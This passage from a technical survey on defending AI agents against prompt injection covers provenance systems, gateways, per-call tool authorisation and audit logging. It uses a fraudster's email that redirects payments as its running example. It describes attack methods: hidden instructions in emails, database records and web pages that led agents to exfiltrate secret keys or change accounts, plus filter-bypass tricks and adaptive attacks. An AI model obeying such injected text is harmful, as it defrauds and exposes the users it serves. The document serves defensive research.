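APPA, a system built by Kravchenko and colleagues, lets the agent create a temporary copy of itself to read the email. The copy inherits the original's labels and adds the suspicious label. It can return an answer in a fixed form, such as a supplier number and a yes or no to whether the bank details have changed. The form cannot include free text, so the email's instructions do not reach the original conversation. When APPA refuses a call, it lists permitted ways to proceed, such as getting one-time approval for that exact call. This approval does not make anything else trusted.

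Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on two sets of tasks, one about known threats to agents and one about office work. It completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and the test, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 attempts with its protection on. Attacks did succeed with the protection off, so weak attacks don't explain the result. When the researchers removed the ways forward from one model's office test, the model completed 35% of tasks, and without the temporary copies it completed 56.5%.

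The researchers compared APPA with two configurations of Fides. On the office tasks, the Fides configurations completed 36% to 46% of tasks and let through 26% to 35% of attacks. The comparison favours APPA, because the researchers set up both Fides configurations themselves and left out many of the rules those tasks depend on, such as which exact recipient may get a document. On the other set of tasks, both Fides configurations completed more than APPA with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, but they let some attacks through.

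The 1,320 attempts also have limited variety because they repeat 44 task designs. Restricting answers to a fixed form does not ensure that they are true. An email can still make the temporary copy answer "no" when the bank details have changed. The company has to decide whether to trust such an answer, and it probably should not do so for a payment.

### Do these designs survive attackers who adapt?

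Filters also looked strong until someone attacked them persistently, so the results for CaMeL and similar systems deserve some suspicion. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most of these results come from fixed attacks. They tried an attack adapted to Progent, a system that checks each tool call against written rules. With a small model, Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack did no better, at 2.6%. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because they used only one model and one hand-written attack.

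In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched more thoroughly for attacks on their own system. Just before each tool call runs, PACE checks where the call's values came from and whether the user's request authorised its effects. The researchers chose 30 attack goals outside what the user had authorised and allowed up to 50 attempts at each. The attacker reached 21 of the goals without a defence and none with PACE. With only 30 goals, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%.

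On AgentDojo tasks with a smaller model, either check alone reduced successful attacks from 37.4% to zero. But the share of completed tasks fell from 76.8% to 64.6% with only the check on permission, and to 13.6% with only the check on where values came from. Most useful work involves some untrusted data, so a rule that refuses all such data also blocks most useful work.

Li and colleagues also ran CaMeL and Fides on newer models and got much worse results than the systems' developers reported. In the worst group of attacks on AgentDojo, CaMeL let through 28% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 36% with GPT-5.6 Luna. On a set of web tasks, Fides let through more attacks than the same models did with no defence. A working label check seems unlikely to have that effect, so the researchers' setup may be partly to blame. A company that plans to use either system should test it with its own tools and policies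 instead of relying on published figures.

These designs look harder to beat than filters, because an attacker who fools the model still has to get past a check that does not read the text as instructions. The check can have bugs or a bad policy, but rewording the email is less likely to defeat it.

### Why a gateway cannot do this alone

All these designs depend on knowing where each piece of text came from. The invoice service has this information because it fetched the email, but the information is often lost by the time the request reaches the gateway.

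Many programs build a prompt by joining strings. The invoice service might put the clerk's question and the supplier's email in one message with the user's tag. The gateway would then receive a single block of text, with nothing that reliably marks where the question ends and the email begins. Even if the service correctly tags the email as tool output, the model's summary of it goes into the next request as the model's own output, so any instruction repeated in the summary would no longer carry the email's tag.

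Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this kind of loss with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The first agent fetched the data from a database where the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The second put its summary in an ordinary message to the third, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and sent the data to the attacker. The researchers fixed this by giving agents a separate channel for untrusted values, so that the receiving planner never reads them. The average attack success rate in their tests fell from 0.2% to zero.

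A gateway that receives only the finished message is in a similar position to the third agent. It could try to work out the origins by comparing texts, but that is difficult even with much better records. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a tool that traces how untrusted content flows through an agent's paraphrases, decisions and stored memories. It found 93.5% of such flows on the researchers' own benchmark. But it works after the event and needs the agent's full log, including tool runs and memory operations, and a gateway for model requests does not have all of that.

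The service could label each passage and send the labels to the gateway, which could then refuse requests that combined untrusted text with a dangerous tool. But labelling is the difficult part, and the gateway would have to rely on the service to do it correctly. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of Fides treats unlabelled data as trusted, so a developer who forgets a label creates a vulnerability.

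Kravchenko and colleagues usefully distinguish what a tool gateway can do from what requires control over the model's context. A gateway between an agent and its tools can check calls before they run and examine the results. The temporary copies need something that controls what goes into the context, which could be the agent's own software or a proxy in front of the model. A language model gateway could also do this, but it would then have to assemble the prompts itself, which would make it part of the calling service.

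### An illustration: two identities for one service

When a service separates instructions from untrusted text, per-service authorisation can still support that separation. The hypothetical arrangement below develops the earlier idea of splitting the invoice service in two.

The invoice service runs its planner and its reader as separate programs, each with its own workload identity. The gateway gives them different grants:

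```
service: spiffe://example.com/invoice-planner
models: [small-1]
tools: [change_payment_record]

service: spiffe://example.com/invoice-reader
models: [small-1]
tools: []
max_output_tokens: 200
```

When a clerk asks about an email, the planner sends the question to the model and gets back a program. The interpreter runs the program and gives the reader the email's ID. The reader fetches the email and sends it to the model with a narrow question. Suppose a developer later copies code from the planner into the reader, and the reader's requests start to include the definition of `change_payment_record`. The gateway refuses them because the reader's list of tools is empty. Without the separate grant, the mistake might go unnoticed until an attacker found it.

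The company also has to keep emails away from the planner. The gateway cannot do this, because it lets the planner send any text and would not detect an email in a request. The mailbox can enforce the restriction by accepting only the reader's identity. The planner and the reader should also have separate credentials, or a bug in one could send requests under the other's name.

An empty tool list doesn't make the reader's answers safe. The model can still write text that looks like a tool call, which the service must not run. The model can also return a thief's account number in the right format. The interpreter receives that number as data from an email and must check whether `change_payment_record` may use it.

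## Authorising the tool calls a model proposes

Per-call authorisation decides whether to allow a tool call after the model has proposed it and before any code runs it. The decision depends on the values in the call as well as the name of the tool. For `change_payment_record`, for example, it includes whether the tool may use the account number in the call.

Suppose a clerk asks the invoice service to deal with the latest email from supplier S-1042, and a fraudster wrote the email. The model proposes this:

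```
change_payment_record(supplier="S-1042", new_account="20-00-00 41775532")
```

The tool exists, the company granted the service access to it, and both arguments have the right format. The call is wrong only because the account belongs to the fraudster.

### Offering a tool and allowing a call

The `tools` line in the service's grant controls tool exposure, which is the set of tools a model is offered. That is enough for a program that only writes summaries. But a program that updates payment records needs `change_payment_record`, and once the model has that tool, limiting tool exposure can't prevent it from using a stolen account instead of a confirmed one.

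Some developers don't limit which tools a model can see and only tell it which ones to use. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) compared this approach with removing the other tools at a proxy. Three models received 200 tasks designed to get them to use a tool outside their role. In one task, an analytics assistant got a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, demanding an urgent $5,000 refund, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the refund tool. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

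| Model | No instructions | Told which tools it may use | Other tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list. The other figures may be too high for ordinary use, because Uppala made the models choose a tool every time. In a separate test that let them decline, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool for 99 of 100 requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy, but Llama 3.1 8B still called one for 87 of them. All three are small, older models, and current ones may follow such instructions better, but a company would have to test each new model to find out. Removing the tools works with any model, and the proxy took a median of only 1.5 milliseconds to produce the shorter list.

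Uppala's proxy checks the tool again when a call arrives, because an injected instruction can name a tool that the model was never offered. This second check compares the tool with the agent's role and ignores the arguments, so the fraudster's call would pass.

### What three toolkits check by default

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three toolkits for building agents to see what each does between receiving a tool call from the model and running it. The related frameworks LangChain and LangGraph are counted as one toolkit.

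| Toolkit | What limits the tools | What happens to the argument values |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The developer's list of tools | The toolkit usually checks their format, then passes them to the tool |
| LlamaIndex | The developer's list of tools | The toolkit passes them to the tool |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A list of actions and the permissions of the company's Stripe key | The toolkit forwards amounts, customers and payment references to Stripe |

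All three frameworks limited which tools were available, but by default none refused a call because of its argument values. To demonstrate the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic sent LangChain a fixed call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's in a mock payment system, and LangChain ran it. A similar demonstration worked on LlamaIndex.

The audit covered particular versions of the public code, not any checks Stripe may run on its own servers. Mellafe Zuvic describes the results as defaults that need hardening, not as vulnerabilities. That seems fair, because a general-purpose toolkit has no way to check which bank accounts a company has confirmed. But a developer could see a list of permitted tools and wrongly assume that the toolkit handles authorisation.

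LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes an optional feature that developers can use to pause calls to chosen tools until a person approves them. The developer can also supply a function that checks the arguments and pauses only some calls, such as those with an unconfirmed account number. That function runs again after the person answers, and if the call no longer needs review, the tool runs even if the person rejected it. This could happen if a colleague confirmed the account number while the reviewer was deciding.

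If a person is asked to approve every call, a fraudulent prompt may get little scrutiny, because users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, as Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) note in *ToolFence*. It seems better to let code decide the clear cases and ask people only about the rest.

### ScopeGate, stage by stage

Mellafe Zuvic wrote a program called ScopeGate to supply the missing check. No model takes part in its decisions. In outline, it works like this:

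```
decide(call, context, policy):
    if policy does not list call.tool:             deny (scope)
    rule = policy[call.tool]
    for each restricted argument:
        if its value is not on its allowed list:   deny (authorisation)
    if rule.money:
        if not (amount is finite
                and 0 <= amount <= rule.ceiling):  deny (money)
    if rule needs an idempotency key
            and context has none:                  deny (idempotency)
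    allow
    on any error:                                  deny
```

An idempotency key identifies one intended action, such as a payment, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeated request and not pay twice. ScopeGate takes the key from the surrounding program, never from the model. It only checks that a key is present, so the tool still has to detect repeated keys.

Suppose the invoice company's policy lists `change_payment_record`, restricts `supplier` to known suppliers, restricts `new_account` to accounts that staff have confirmed by telephone, and requires an idempotency key. The table shows what happens to the fraudster's call and a legitimate one at each stage.

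| Stage | Fraudster's account | Confirmed account |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Pass | Pass |
| Authorisation | Deny, because the account is not on the list | Pass |
| Money | Not reached | Pass, because the call has no amount |
| Idempotency | Not reached | Pass, because the service supplied a key |
| Result | The record stays as it was | The tool runs |

The check works only if the attacker can't change the list. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that nothing in the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly or in advance. If the company used a model to read emails about new bank accounts and add them to the confirmed list, the fraudster could get an account added by email, and a later payment to it would pass the check.

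The published algorithm compares each argument only with its own list, so it would accept supplier S-1042 together with an account that staff had confirmed for a different supplier. A dishonest supplier with a confirmed account could use this gap to collect another supplier's payments. The company can close the gap by checking that the account belongs to the supplier, but someone has to think of adding that check. *Agenra* (2026) acknowledges that even a checker whose core functions come with mathematical proofs can't enforce a rule missing from its policy.

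### Testing ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic first tried 48 prepared ways to bypass the check, including invisible characters, lookalike letters, misspelled tool names and odd amounts. ScopeGate allowed none of them. In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 acted as the attacker and received ScopeGate's reason for each refusal. In 40 rounds, it produced 29 unauthorised calls, nine malformed ones and two harmless ones. ScopeGate refused every unauthorised call and allowed both harmless ones.

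The prepared attacks did expose a bug in an earlier version. Programming languages use the value NaN, short for "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is larger than something returns false. The earlier version refused an amount only if it was larger than the ceiling, so NaN passed. The current version requires the amount to be a finite number within the range, which excludes NaN. The spending rule in the invoice service's grant avoids the same mistake.

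These results are believable, mostly because comparing an account number with a short list is easy. The tests are weaker evidence of how often ScopeGate would block legitimate work. In the main test of this, it refused none of ten harmless calls, but with so few calls, the true rate of wrong refusals could still be about a quarter.

The need for such a check depends on how often models propose bad calls. In the 27-model test described earlier, cheaper models attempted the forbidden action at an average rate of 0.603, and flagships at 0.189. The test environment blocked every real effect, so none of these attempts caused a breach. Individual models ranged from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never attempted the action, to GPT-4o mini, which attempted it every time.

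Mellafe Zuvic also tested the effect of wording by comparing a crude injected instruction with one that presented the same action as a necessary part of the user's task. With the second wording, the attempt rate rose from 0.283 to 1.000 for GLM-4.7 and from 0.027 to 0.459 for Mistral Large. A company that tests its model only with crude attacks could therefore conclude that it doesn't need to check the model's tool calls.

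### Where the check can run

A gateway for model requests receives the proposed tool call in the model's response, so it can block the call before the service gets it. LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail* describes rules that allow or deny tools by name, with a default for tools that no rule covers. It also shows a rule that restricts an argument by requiring every email recipient to have an address at one company.

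However, the gateway cannot control what the invoice service runs afterwards. A bug could make the service repeat an old call, and an attacker who controls the service can run the function without asking a model. The gateway may also be the source of a bad call. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) cites a study that examined 428 model routers and found malicious code inserted into returned tool calls. A company therefore also needs a check at the tool itself.

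| Where the check runs | What it examines | How a harmful call could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | The call in the model's response | The service runs a different call |
| Calling service | The call, and possibly where its values came from | A bug or an attacker in the service skips the check |
| Tool gateway | The call that the service sends to the tool | The service reaches the tool directly |
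| The tool | The call that is about to run | Another program changes the records directly |

The invoice company would probably be safest moving `change_payment_record` into a small, separate program. That program would check every call, and only its database account could change payment records, so the invoice service would have to send it a request for each change. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a more general version, which keeps the policy and its keys on a separate machine so that a hijacked agent can't change the policy.

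The arguments also must not change between the check and the action. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a program that computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the approved call. The program computes the hash again just before the tool runs and refuses the call if the two differ. Human approval can work the same way, so that a payment can't go to a different account from the one the person approved.

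A company with many tools may prefer a tool gateway, which can apply one set of rules to all of them. Many of these gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, the protocol has no built-in step for checking a call against a policy before it runs, so the gateway has to add one.

AWS made a gateway check on tool calls generally available on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). An example rule in AWS's *Policy Overview* lets a particular user process refunds under $500. The gateway takes the user's identity from a signed token and the amount from the call's arguments. The rule permits a $450 refund, but no rule permits a $600 one, so the gateway refuses it. A rule that forbids a call overrides any that permit it. Administrators can try out rules in a mode that only logs the decisions.

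The same gateway also limits which tools the agent sees. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the gateway leaves any tool the rules would always refuse off the list it gives the agent. AWS also has an analysis tool for finding mistakes in the rules, which are easy to make. In one example, a rule permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and an administrator narrows the exception to orders of more than 200. The new rule permits a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old one refused, even though the new rule is longer and looks stricter.

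Other tool gateways differ in whether their rules can use argument values, which an administrator could easily miss. agentgateway's *MCP authorization* warns that its rules for MCP can use a tool's name but not its arguments. An administrator who wants to check an account number has to write a separate kind of policy. Envoy AI Gateway's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Gateway* shows a single rule that covers the caller, the tool and the text of an argument. However, that gateway exposes every tool on a server unless someone sets a filter.

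A check also needs a rule for what happens when it can't run. LiteLLM's *Rubrik Guardrail* describes an option that sends proposed tool calls to an outside service for approval. If that service is unreachable, LiteLLM lets the calls through unchanged. That may be acceptable for a weather lookup, but payment calls should be refused.

### Values that depend on the request

A fixed list suits bank accounts because a company can confirm them in advance. It doesn't suit a request such as "pay the recipient named in this bill", where the right value depends on the bill.

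ToolFence, the system built by Li, Cao and Xiao, therefore writes new rules for each request. A model that receives only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools puts each argument into one of three groups:

| Kind of argument | What the check requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The exact value in the request or a trusted record | "$100" |
| Derived | A value that appeared in the output of a named source | The recipient named in the bill |
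| Free | Nothing | The wording of a note |

Ordinary code then checks every call against these rules and counts how often each permission has been used. If another message names a different recipient for the $100, the code blocks the call, because that name didn't come from the bill. If the rules leave out a legitimate step, a separate model can review the step and grant permission.

With the model Qwen3-Max, ToolFence reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. Tasks took 1.63 times as long as without protection, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL. On AgentLAB, whose attacks unfold over many steps, ToolFence reduced the success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%.

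This design would not have protected the invoice company. If the clerk asks the service to use the account number in the supplier's latest email, the email is the named source. A fraudster who wrote that email, or who broke into the supplier's mailbox, can supply an account number that the rule accepts. The confirmed list is slower but safer, because the confirmation comes by another route.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) is stricter. It requires every value that determines whom or what an action affects, such as a recipient or an amount, to appear in the user's request. Otherwise the system has to ask the user. The researchers tested it with 15 models, most of them small, and none of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 without protection. But the models completed 29.0% of tasks under attack with CapLite and 50.2% without it. Most of the loss came from small models planning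 badly in advance, while unanswered questions to users accounted for only 8% to 12% of the failures. A larger model might therefore lose less, though the tests didn't include any of the largest ones.

A value can also come from a trusted source and still be wrong. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a summary to "my manager", and the assistant takes the legal team's address from the company directory. The summary goes to the wrong people, even though there was no attack. Ameur and colleagues wrote 50 cases like this. A check on where the value came from allowed all 50. Their system, IntentFlow, also compares the value with what the user asked for, and it allowed none.

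These tests were considerably easier for IntentFlow because the researchers supplied a correct statement of what each user wanted, which a deployed system would have to work out from the request. In a separate test on database and service addresses, IntentFlow was so strict that it allowed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests. It allowed 28 when it could ask the user about unclear cases, though this assumes that the user always answered correctly.

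### Arguments made of free text

Free text is the hardest part of per-call authorisation. A gateway can check an account number against a list of allowed values, but nobody can list every acceptable email.

Suppose the invoice service also gets a tool for replying to suppliers, `send_email(to, body)`. The company can allow only suppliers' known addresses in `to`, but a malicious email could still make the model include another supplier's prices in `body` or tell the recipient to send future refunds to a new account.

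In the main test by Ameur and colleagues, IntentFlow allowed none of 134 attacks on arguments such as recipients, file paths and attachments, but it allowed 24 of 32 attacks on the content being sent or saved. The eight it stopped all changed the date of an event, which is easy to compare with the request. It missed every attack on email subjects, event descriptions and file contents. CapLite and ToolFence also leave free text unchecked.

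Some narrower checks can help. *ActGov* (2026) includes a check that the links in a Slack message came from the user's request or a trusted earlier result, which would catch many phishing links. aiAuthZ limits the size of each write, so a hijacked agent can't copy out a whole database in one call. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a monitor that searches a call's arguments for protected values, including some altered versions that the company has registered in advance. It could find another supplier's account number in `body`, but would presumably miss a loose description of that supplier's prices.

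A company could also have a second model read the message. *MetaPermit* (2026) makes this safer by limiting the model to choosing labels from fixed sets, such as whether an argument matches the user's request, and leaving the decision to a policy engine. An attacker then has to make the model choose a particular combination of wrong labels, which is harder than getting it to answer "allow". But the model still reads the attacker's text, which could influence the labels it chooses.

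There is also a mathematical limit on any check that has only text to go on. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) considers a system that must accept genuine records and refuse forged ones, and proves that:

```
p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)
```

Here `p_L` is the probability that the system accepts a genuine record, and `p_A` is the probability that it accepts a forged one. `TV` is the total variation distance, which measures from 0 to 1 how different genuine and forged records look. If the distance is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 85% of forgeries. If the forgeries are perfect, the distance is 0 and the system accepts both equally often. A better prompt or a stronger model can't change this, so the system needs information from outside the text, such as a reliable record of who wrote it.

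The simplest remedy is often to avoid free text. The invoice service could choose from a few replies that staff have written, such as "We have received invoice [number]", and fill in a number that the company can check. For messages that need original wording, the service can save a draft for a clerk to send. This loses some of the convenience of a language model, but many routine emails don't need much original wording.

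### Calls that do harm only in combination

A check that approves tool calls one at a time can approve a harmful series of them. Twenty refunds of $499 each pass a $500 limit, but together they cost $9,980. The company can prevent this by also checking the running total of refunds.

In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a live agent that could break a rule about users' consent by combining permitted actions. It did so in 22 of 60 runs. Checking whether each action fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, while a check that considered the combination prevented every case.

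Other violations don't show up even in a complete run. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday when the user's Monday appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday when that appointment is a confidential interview. The user is free on both days in either case, so each offer is allowed by itself. But the choice between them depends on the reason the user is busy on Monday, and an outsider who learned the pattern could work out that reason.

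The researchers prove that a check limited to one run at a time can't detect this kind of leak without also raising false alarms. Each run complies with the rule on its own, so flagging either one would be a mistake. Nine language models approved almost all of the actions when they judged them separately, but identified the problem when they saw both runs together. None of the six existing safeguards the researchers surveyed compares runs, and a company has to keep records of its runs to compare them.

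## What the gateway logs and what the logs can prove

A company can only compare runs if it has kept records of them, and the gateway is the natural place to record model requests. The table shows the records for two of the invoice service's requests described earlier: the morning summary, which the gateway allowed, and the developer's afternoon experiment with `large-1`, which it refused. The identifiers, times and version number are made up.

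| Field | Morning summary | Afternoon experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | `gw-7f3a91` | `gw-80c4d2` |
| Time | 09:14:07 | 15:42:31 |
| Calling service | `invoice-service` | `invoice-service` |
| Person served | `clerk@example.com` | None |
| Model asked for | `small-1` | `large-1` |
| Model used | `small-1`, European endpoint | None |
| Policy version | 318 | 318 |
| Decision | Allowed | Refused: model not in grant |
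| New input, cached input and output tokens | 2,000, 4,000 and 400 | None |
| Cost | $0.0132 | $0 |
| Tools offered | `change_payment_record` | `change_payment_record` |
| Tools called | None | None |

The log needs separate fields for the model requested and the model used. A service can request an alias, such as `small-latest`, which may point to a different model next month, and a gateway can fall back to another model during an outage.

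The usage record that Sasidharan and colleagues describe has most of these fields, along with timings and the provider's response status. Their published list doesn't include the policy version, which seems worth adding. PayPal keeps a history of policy changes and writes each entry in the same database transaction as the change. But copies of the gateway load a new policy at slightly different times, so the time of a request made near a change isn't enough to identify which version applied to it.

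PayPal's gateway also compares the tools that programs offer with the tools that models call, and recommends removing those that only take up tokens. A security team could use the same comparison to remove unneeded tools from a service's grant. If the invoice service hasn't called `change_payment_record` in three months, it probably doesn't need that tool.

A refused request costs nothing, so a system built only for billing might not record it. PayPal records refusals with the same details about the caller as other requests. Refusals can be an early warning, since a service that suddenly requests six models it has never used may be under someone else's control.

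### Where records get lost

PayPal's control service originally queued usage records in memory before sending them on, and it lost records without any sign. Sasidharan and colleagues found four ways this happened and moved usage recording to Envoy's access log, which the proxy writes for every request, even when the control service is down.

| What happens | With the queue | With the access log |
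|---|---|---|
| Records arrive faster than the queue empties | New records disappear | There is no queue to fill |
| Sending a record keeps failing | It disappears after the last retry | It waits on the machine's disk |
| The program shuts down | Records still in the queue disappear | Records already on disk survive |
| The caller disconnects before the answer ends | The gateway never creates a record | Envoy still writes one |

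The last of these is the most worrying for security, because the queue depended on the trailers that follow an answer. A caller could presumably have read nearly all of an answer and disconnected without leaving a usage record.

The new arrangement can still lose a limited number of records. If the proxy crashes, it loses at most a few seconds of entries that it has not yet written out. If a whole machine fails, it loses a few seconds of entries that the logging program has not yet sent elsewhere. At the rate in PayPal's benchmark, about 1,100 requests a second for each instance, five seconds would be around 5,600 records. Losing them would hardly affect a monthly bill, but it could matter to an investigator if an attacker had caused the crash.

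The logging program may also send the same record twice, so the data warehouse keeps one row for each request identifier. Clients must not choose the identifier, because a service could make a hundred requests look like one by giving them all the same identifier, or might displace another service's row by copying its identifier. PayPal configured Envoy to ignore any identifier the client supplies and create its own.

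Envoy discards, without warning, any details that the control service adds to a record unless an administrator has listed them as permitted. Without that setting, the log still gained rows, but every column that depended on those details was empty. PayPal's engineers caught this bug only by testing against a real copy of Envoy, which shows why it is worth testing the whole path.

### Metadata or full text

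None of the fields above contains the prompt or the answer. Whether to store those too is the hardest decision about a gateway's log.

The strongest reason to store prompts is to investigate attacks. If the invoice service changes a supplier's account because of a hidden instruction in an email, the metadata shows that the model called `change_payment_record` and when, but not the instruction, which was in the prompt. Without the prompt, an investigator has to find the original email, which someone may have deleted, and guess how the service presented it to the model.

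A log of full prompts contains everything that people and services have sent to a model. For the invoice service, this includes bank details, names, telephone numbers and prices that suppliers regard as confidential. Other services may send source code with passwords in it. Anyone who can read the log can read all of this, including staff who have no access to the original systems. If the gateway logs a prompt before the data-loss filter has run, the log can also contain data that the filter would have removed or blocked.

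The text of prompts and answers also takes up a lot of space. PayPal's 200 billion tokens a day would come to roughly 800 gigabytes of text, at about four bytes a token, while millions of metadata records of a kilobyte each would take up a few gigabytes. PayPal's published usage record has no prompt text, and its metrics service reads copies of requests and answers without storing them.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do, also leaves the text out by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives common names to the details of a model call, such as `gen_ai.request.model` for the model asked for and `gen_ai.response.model` for the model that answered. Fields for the system prompt, the messages and the answer exist, but a developer has to switch them on. The conventions describe three arrangements:

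| Arrangement | Where OpenTelemetry thinks it fits |
|---|---|
| Record no content | The default |
| Put the content in the record itself | Testing, or wherever the volume is manageable and the storage meets privacy rules |
| Store the content elsewhere and put a reference in the record | Production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic |

The third lets a company give many people access to the metadata and very few access to the text.

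These conventions are still officially in development, so names may change. They now have their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. The database company Greptime (2026) confirmed in May that users still had to switch on content capture explicitly in OpenTelemetry's Python library for OpenAI's models. The published fields for a model call don't include a policy version or decision, so a gateway has to add these fields itself.

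In OpenTelemetry, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` includes cached tokens, so its value for the morning summary would be 6,000. A report could easily charge all 6,000 at the full price and put the cost at $0.024 instead of the correct $0.0132.

As a compromise, some companies might store only a hash of each prompt, which can later confirm whether a given text was the one sent. But a hash doesn't hide a text that someone can guess. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* points out that a person who has narrowed a request down to two candidates can hash both and see which one matches. If someone knows everything in an email except an eight-digit account number, a computer can quickly try all 100 million possibilities. Mixing a secret key into the hash would prevent this, as long as the key isn't stored with the log.

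For the invoice service, the gateway could sensibly keep metadata for every request and full text only for those in which the model called `change_payment_record`. The text could go in a separate store that two or three investigators can open. Deleting it after thirty days would be too soon, because the supplier in the earlier example did not complain until March about payments that had stopped in January.

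### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces, will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor it in use.

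The duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists particular uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Annex I covers systems connected with regulated products. A service that summarises suppliers' emails probably belongs to neither group. A system that ranks job applicants for the same company probably would be high-risk, even if its requests went through the same gateway.

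The Act requires both providers and deployers to keep the logs. A provider is whoever puts the AI system on the market or into service, which may not be the company that runs the model. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, requires something different. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. A company that built its own recruitment tool would presumably be both a provider and a deployer.

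*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed these duties, so none of them applies yet. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The amendment left the text of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. In general, a type of system already on the market before its date can stay there without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. For systems in regulated products, the European Commission may limit some duties, including logging, where product law already gives equivalent protection.

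For most systems, the EU AI Act doesn't specify the log's format or fields, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains, so it doesn't settle whether to log metadata or full text. A gateway's records would cover only part of what a recruitment system does, because they don't show how the system used the model's answer or whether a person overruled it.

Help Net Security also notes that a regulator could ask a company to prove that nobody has altered its logs, which ordinary application logs can't do. It would help to send each record straight to a separate store where the gateway's administrators can add records but not change them.

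### Leaks that the answer does not show

Even a complete log can miss what matters in an attack. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) studied an agent that looked up web pages for its user. When the user asked for a summary of a page, the agent automatically loaded the page's title, description and text into the model's context. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the page that told the agent to "verify connectivity" by making a web request to the attacker's server, with the user's secret key in the address.

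The researchers hid the instruction in four places, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the key whole or in pieces. They ran each combination 30 times, for 480 runs in total. The agent sent data to the attacker in 423 of them (88%), and its final answer looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks. In 120 runs with ordinary pages, the agent sent nothing.

The success rate is weak evidence about current products, because the researchers used one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, put the secret directly in its context and gave it almost no security instructions. The finding about harmless answers is more likely to apply to them, because the leak happens in a tool call and the model can still write a good summary afterwards. A company that checks only what its users see would miss the leak.

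In a system with a gateway, how much the log shows depends on what it stores:

| Record | What it shows after such an attack |
|---|---|
| The final answer | An ordinary summary |
| Gateway metadata | The model called the web request tool |
| Gateway log with full text | The address, including the key |
| Log of outgoing network traffic | The attacker's server |

The second row is less useful than it looks, because an agent that reads web pages calls that tool all day. Metadata would be more informative for the invoice service. If a clerk asked for a summary and the record lists `change_payment_record` under tools called, something is wrong, and an automatic alert could catch it. But if the clerk had asked for a change of bank details, the metadata would look the same whether or not the account number was correct.

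When the agent sent the key in four pieces, each request looked more like routine traffic. Only 26% of those runs had sensitive data in the first request, compared with 97% when the agent sent the key whole. These figures need some caution because Lan and colleagues report an even lower rate for the first three requests together, which is impossible under their own definition. The general point is still plausible, and it means an investigator has to read several log entries together.

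Blocking worked better than persuading. In tests of 30 runs each, stricter instructions still let 20 leaks through, and marking the web page as untrusted data stopped none. A list of permitted destinations stopped all of them. (A real attacker might find a way to send data through a permitted site.)

A gateway log also can't show which passage caused an action. Suppose a request contained the clerk's question, a new email and three earlier invoices, and the model then proposed a payment change. A full-text log would contain all five texts and the proposed call, but nothing that connects the call to any one of them. In *Silent Egress*, the same web request could come from an instruction in a page's title or in the text of a link.

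*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an action from what justified it. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. A log that lists events in order does not establish either one.

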